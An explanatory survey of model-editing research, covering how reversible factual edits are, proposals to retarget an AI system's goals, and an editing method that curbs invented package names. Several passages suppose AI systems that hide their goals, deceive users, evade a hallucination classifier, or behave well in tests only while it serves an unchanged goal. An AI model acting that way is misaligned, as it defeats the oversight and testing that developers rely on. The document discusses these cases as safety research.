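Someone who has neither a checkpoint nor the stored change can try to undo an edit by making a second one that restores the original fact. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. For example, after changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, they edited it back to French. They judged how reversible an edit was by how closely the model returned to its original behavior, even if its weights didn't return to their old values, on four measures: the edited prompt, rewordings, similar subjects and perplexity.

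They used ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with facts from CounterFact. The table shows how often each model preferred the true answer to the false one. The rows for unedited models come from Meng and colleagues' earlier tests on larger samples of CounterFact, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, never edited | 77.8% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
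| GPT-2 XL, ROME edit and undo | 99.9% | 96.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT edit and undo | 98.9% | 96.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-J, never edited | 84.8% | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME edit and undo | 99.9% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT edit and undo | 99.7% | 98.3% | 83.5% |

Scores for similar subjects had fallen by about one to five points after the first edit, and the second brought them back to normal. Median perplexity stayed within 0.04% of its original value. But the unedited models had favoured the false answer for roughly a fifth of the edited facts, and after the second edit they almost never did. Correcting those mistakes may be welcome, but a true undo would have restored them. Caddeo and colleagues also conclude that a reverse edit doesn't fully restore a model's earlier behaviour.

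Fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-J shows the problem more clearly. The first edit cut the score on similar subjects to 10.2%, and the reverse edit raised it to 99.3%, far above the unedited model's level. In CounterFact, the similar subjects share the edited fact's true answer. For Darrieux, these are other native speakers of French, so training the model to output "French" again probably made it output "French" for all of them. Median perplexity was 2.1% above the original after the first edit and 7.9% above it after the reverse edit, so the reverse edit moved the model further from the original.

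In rare cases ROME ruined the model, and the reverse edit didn't repair it. Editing the same four facts out of 1,000 caused this in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. After the edit about a place called Arthur, perplexity averaged about 28,000 across the two models, and the reverse edit raised it to almost 18 million. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the kind of fact is the cause, such as which cities are twinned. The known mistake in ROME's code is a more likely cause, because all four subjects ("Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay") are single words at the start of the prompt. MEMIT caused no such collapses.

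Each test covered one round of editing and undoing on a fresh copy of the model, so the results don't show what happens when someone reverses an early edit after many later ones.

Edits are easiest to undo when the method keeps them outside the original weights. GRACE can delete a stored edit, and Caddeo and colleagues describe a newer method, SoLA, that gives each edit its own LoRA adapter. Switching off one adapter is safe only if the others don't depend on it. An adapter trained while an earlier one was active could fail once the earlier one is switched off.

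## Proposals to edit an AI system's goals

The edits described so far change what a model says or how it says it, but some AI safety researchers would like to change a system's goals. A goal here is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about across many situations. Developers might want to change a goal because they specified it badly, the system learned something other than what they rewarded, or they changed their minds. The evidence so far consists of arguments and a few experiments on small game-playing agents.

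### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a method called "Just Retarget the Search": find the system's internal concept of what people want, find the search process it uses to make plans, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. This would remove the inner alignment problem, which is that training can produce a system with a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. People would still have to choose the right goal, which is the outer alignment problem.

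A route planner illustrates the idea. A* search, a standard algorithm, finds a short path through a maze by first exploring the squares with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps left. The estimate can be the straight-line distance to the target. From square (6, 5) to a target at (9, 9), that distance is 5. If someone moves the target to (6, 1), the distance becomes 4, and the rest of the program works as before. Anyone who could find the target's two coordinates inside a running planner could change its destination to any square.

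For this to work on a trained AI system, four things must be true:

1. The system contains a general search process.
2. It represents the target separately from the search.
3. People can find that representation.
4. People can replace it with the goal they intend.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that capable systems rely on general search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work lies in coming up with them, and a new target may not change how the model does that. Wentworth replied that search needn't be brute force, and that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. For example, the straight-line estimate comes from ignoring the walls and works for any target.

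There is now some evidence that training can produce search. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes studies of an agent that had learned to plan by searching from both ends of a problem, though the agent's environment made retargeting infeasible. But *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers don't know what counts as search, or which algorithms to expect in a network.

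Even a system that searches may not have a target that can be replaced. The chess program Stockfish combines search with rules tuned for winning. One commenter noted that those rules would help little if the aim were to have as many pawns as possible. The reply was that such specialised systems aren't the most dangerous ones, and that a general system needs a search it can apply to new problems. Shah then asked which target to replace, since such a system would keep setting itself new subgoals. Wentworth answered that it would be the "outermost call", the overall goal that the subgoals serve. Shah accepted this design as plausible but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

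Finding the target requires matching a human idea to the system's own concepts, which *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) calls difficult. A deceptive system might also hide its goal. Wentworth suggests retargeting repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system has time to form, but the tools would then have to recognise a partly formed search.

Replacing the target is risky because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a very capable system. Wentworth concedes that the method isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a system's concepts than "human values". Wentworth also argues that if the method's assumptions fail, many other safety plans fail too, and the system may not be very dangerous anyway. But nobody has shown that dangerous abilities require general search, so such a system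 could still be dangerous.

### The mouse and the cheese

The closest experiment to Wentworth's proposal used a network that moves a mouse through mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project supervised by Alexander Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

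A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds to the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese. The researchers chose a square in the maze and set the single matching activation in one of the 11, channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight there. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step. For example, if a path has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.18, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.65. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 with one activation changed in each of the 11 channels.

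A score of 0.647 per step gives only about a 1% chance of walking ten steps without a wrong move. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

The edit may also have changed the mouse's perception rather than its goal. If channel 55 records where the cheese is, the edit makes the network register cheese where there is none, and the mouse still wants cheese. A second experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese, then subtracted that direction from the network's activations as the mouse moved. The mouse mostly behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though not in every maze. Adding the direction didn't make it seek cheese more. The direction worked in other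 mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a direction for wanting cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

Members of the team have replied that any motivation in a network must consist of parts that aren't themselves motivations. On this view, a channel that locates the cheese is part of the mechanism that draws the mouse towards it. That is reasonable as a description of the network, but retargeting would have to make the mouse seek something else while it still saw the cheese correctly. One member also agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't reliably control what a smarter agent does.

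*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* looked for a stored goal in an agent with about five million weights that plays Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's next achievement from its activations, but classifiers given only information from the game did as well, so the predictions gave no sign of a stored goal. Steering the activations along the classifiers' directions didn't redirect the agent either.

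Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. But this method needs a training run for each goal, and the researcher thinks it strengthened existing reflexes rather than redirecting a planner.

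### Why editing facts isn't enough

Most editing research concerns facts. Michael Ripa argues in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023) that editing facts can't align a system. Suppose developers want to stop a chatbot from helping anyone find poisonous mushrooms, so they replace every fact about where such mushrooms grow with a random one. If the chatbot's goal was to get people poisoned, it would still have that goal, and could pursue it by exaggerating the benefits of foraging or claiming that governments have eradicated poisonous mushrooms. It could also relearn the facts from a document that a user pastes in. The developers would probably miss some facts, and a capable model might work out that someone had edited it.

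Ripa's example assumes a chatbot that wants to do harm. If the chatbot only answers questions, deleting the facts could still make it less useful to a poisoner.

For alignment, Ripa wants edits that change a model's decisions and goals, starting with easier targets such as its understanding of a programming language's rules. Nobody can list by hand all the facts that support a goal, so a program should choose edits by their effect on behaviour. Self-rewriting does something similar, but to raise scores on mathematics problems. Ripa also wants researchers to test edited models as agents that act over many steps, for instance in text games that measure manipulative behaviour.

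### Shaping what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes "intentional design", which uses interpretability tools during training to control what a model learns from each example. It rejects the idea of writing networks by hand.

Ordinary training on mathematics written in pirate speech teaches a model both the mathematics and the pirate speech. Goodfire splits the gradient into the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, it multiplies the feature's direction by the gradient, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. The feature labels then show what the text would teach, which here also includes encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could keep the mathematics and reject the rest.

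Removing the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still favours pirate speech and the model learns to produce it another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but gives no measurements for the pirate example. It does report reducing hallucinations by using a classifier's outputs as rewards. A model trained this way might learn to produce hallucinations that the classifier misses, so Goodfire ran the classifier on a frozen copy of the model. After the model had been trained on billions of tokens, the classifier could still detect hallucinations in it.

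| Approach | What people must know | How it could fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Retargeting the search | Where the search and its target are, and which internal concept matches the intended goal | The edit changes a belief or a subgoal, or the concept matches only in familiar situations |
| Editing facts | Every fact that supports the unwanted behaviour | The system reaches the same end with other knowledge |
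| Intentional design | What each example would teach, even as the model changes | The model learns the unwanted trait in a form that the tools can't detect |

Intentional design can start with less knowledge than retargeting, because even a rough label may help to shape a broad trait such as caution. But the labels can go out of date as training changes the model. Retargeting requires a precise understanding of one mechanism, and ordinary tests may not reveal a mistake. Edited models can give a new answer while classifying it as false. Similarly, a system that kept its old goal after an edit could behave well in tests whenever doing so served that goal.

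Intentional design also makes it harder to check the result, since tools that guided the training no longer give independent evidence about the model. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with different, slower ones. It acknowledges that both sets may miss the same flaws, and that all solutions to this problem are still hypothetical.

### Stopping a model from inventing software

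Editing has already been used to address a narrow safety problem. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a harmful package under the invented name. In July 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, which introduced BOUND, a method for making models invent packages less often. They tested it on three models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. For each edit, they used 50 prompts that often led the model to invent packages.

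BOUND measures how strongly the model prefers invented names to real ones, then uses gradients to find the five weight matrices that most affect this preference. It trains small LoRA adapters on those matrices to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely, while discouraging other changes. The whole process takes under two minutes.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that the researchers hadn't used for editing:

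| Method | Answers with an invented package | Share of package names that were invented | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84% | 43% | 82% |
| BOUND | 40% | 20% | 84% |
| Full fine-tuning | 56% | 35% | 83% |
| MEMIT | 74% | 39% | 83% |
| DINM, a method for editing behaviour | 4% | 6% | 26% |
| ROME | 16% | 43% | 1% |

Models edited with DINM or ROME gave fewer answers with invented packages mainly because they often named no package. Choosing an edit by the first column alone would therefore mean picking one of the two most damaging edits.

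Across the three models, BOUND cut the share of invented names from 44.2% to 15.3%. In a smaller test, the share was 15.1% when BOUND chose the matrices and 21.5% when they were chosen at random. On HumanEval, a test of general programming, changes in first-try accuracy ranged from a 1.4-point loss to a 0.6-point gain.

The repair carried over only partly to other tasks. The share of invented names fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote installation commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote whole programs.

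This problem is much easier than changing a goal. Liu and colleagues could count the mistakes because a public index of Python packages shows which names are real, but no such list exists for a system's goals. A new goal would also have to hold in every task, including untested ones, whereas BOUND's effect was much weaker when the models wrote programs. The edit makes certain names less likely without changing what the model is trying to achieve. If a model wanted someone to install harmful software, it could recommend a harmful package that really exists, and that would count as a valid answer under the study's measures.
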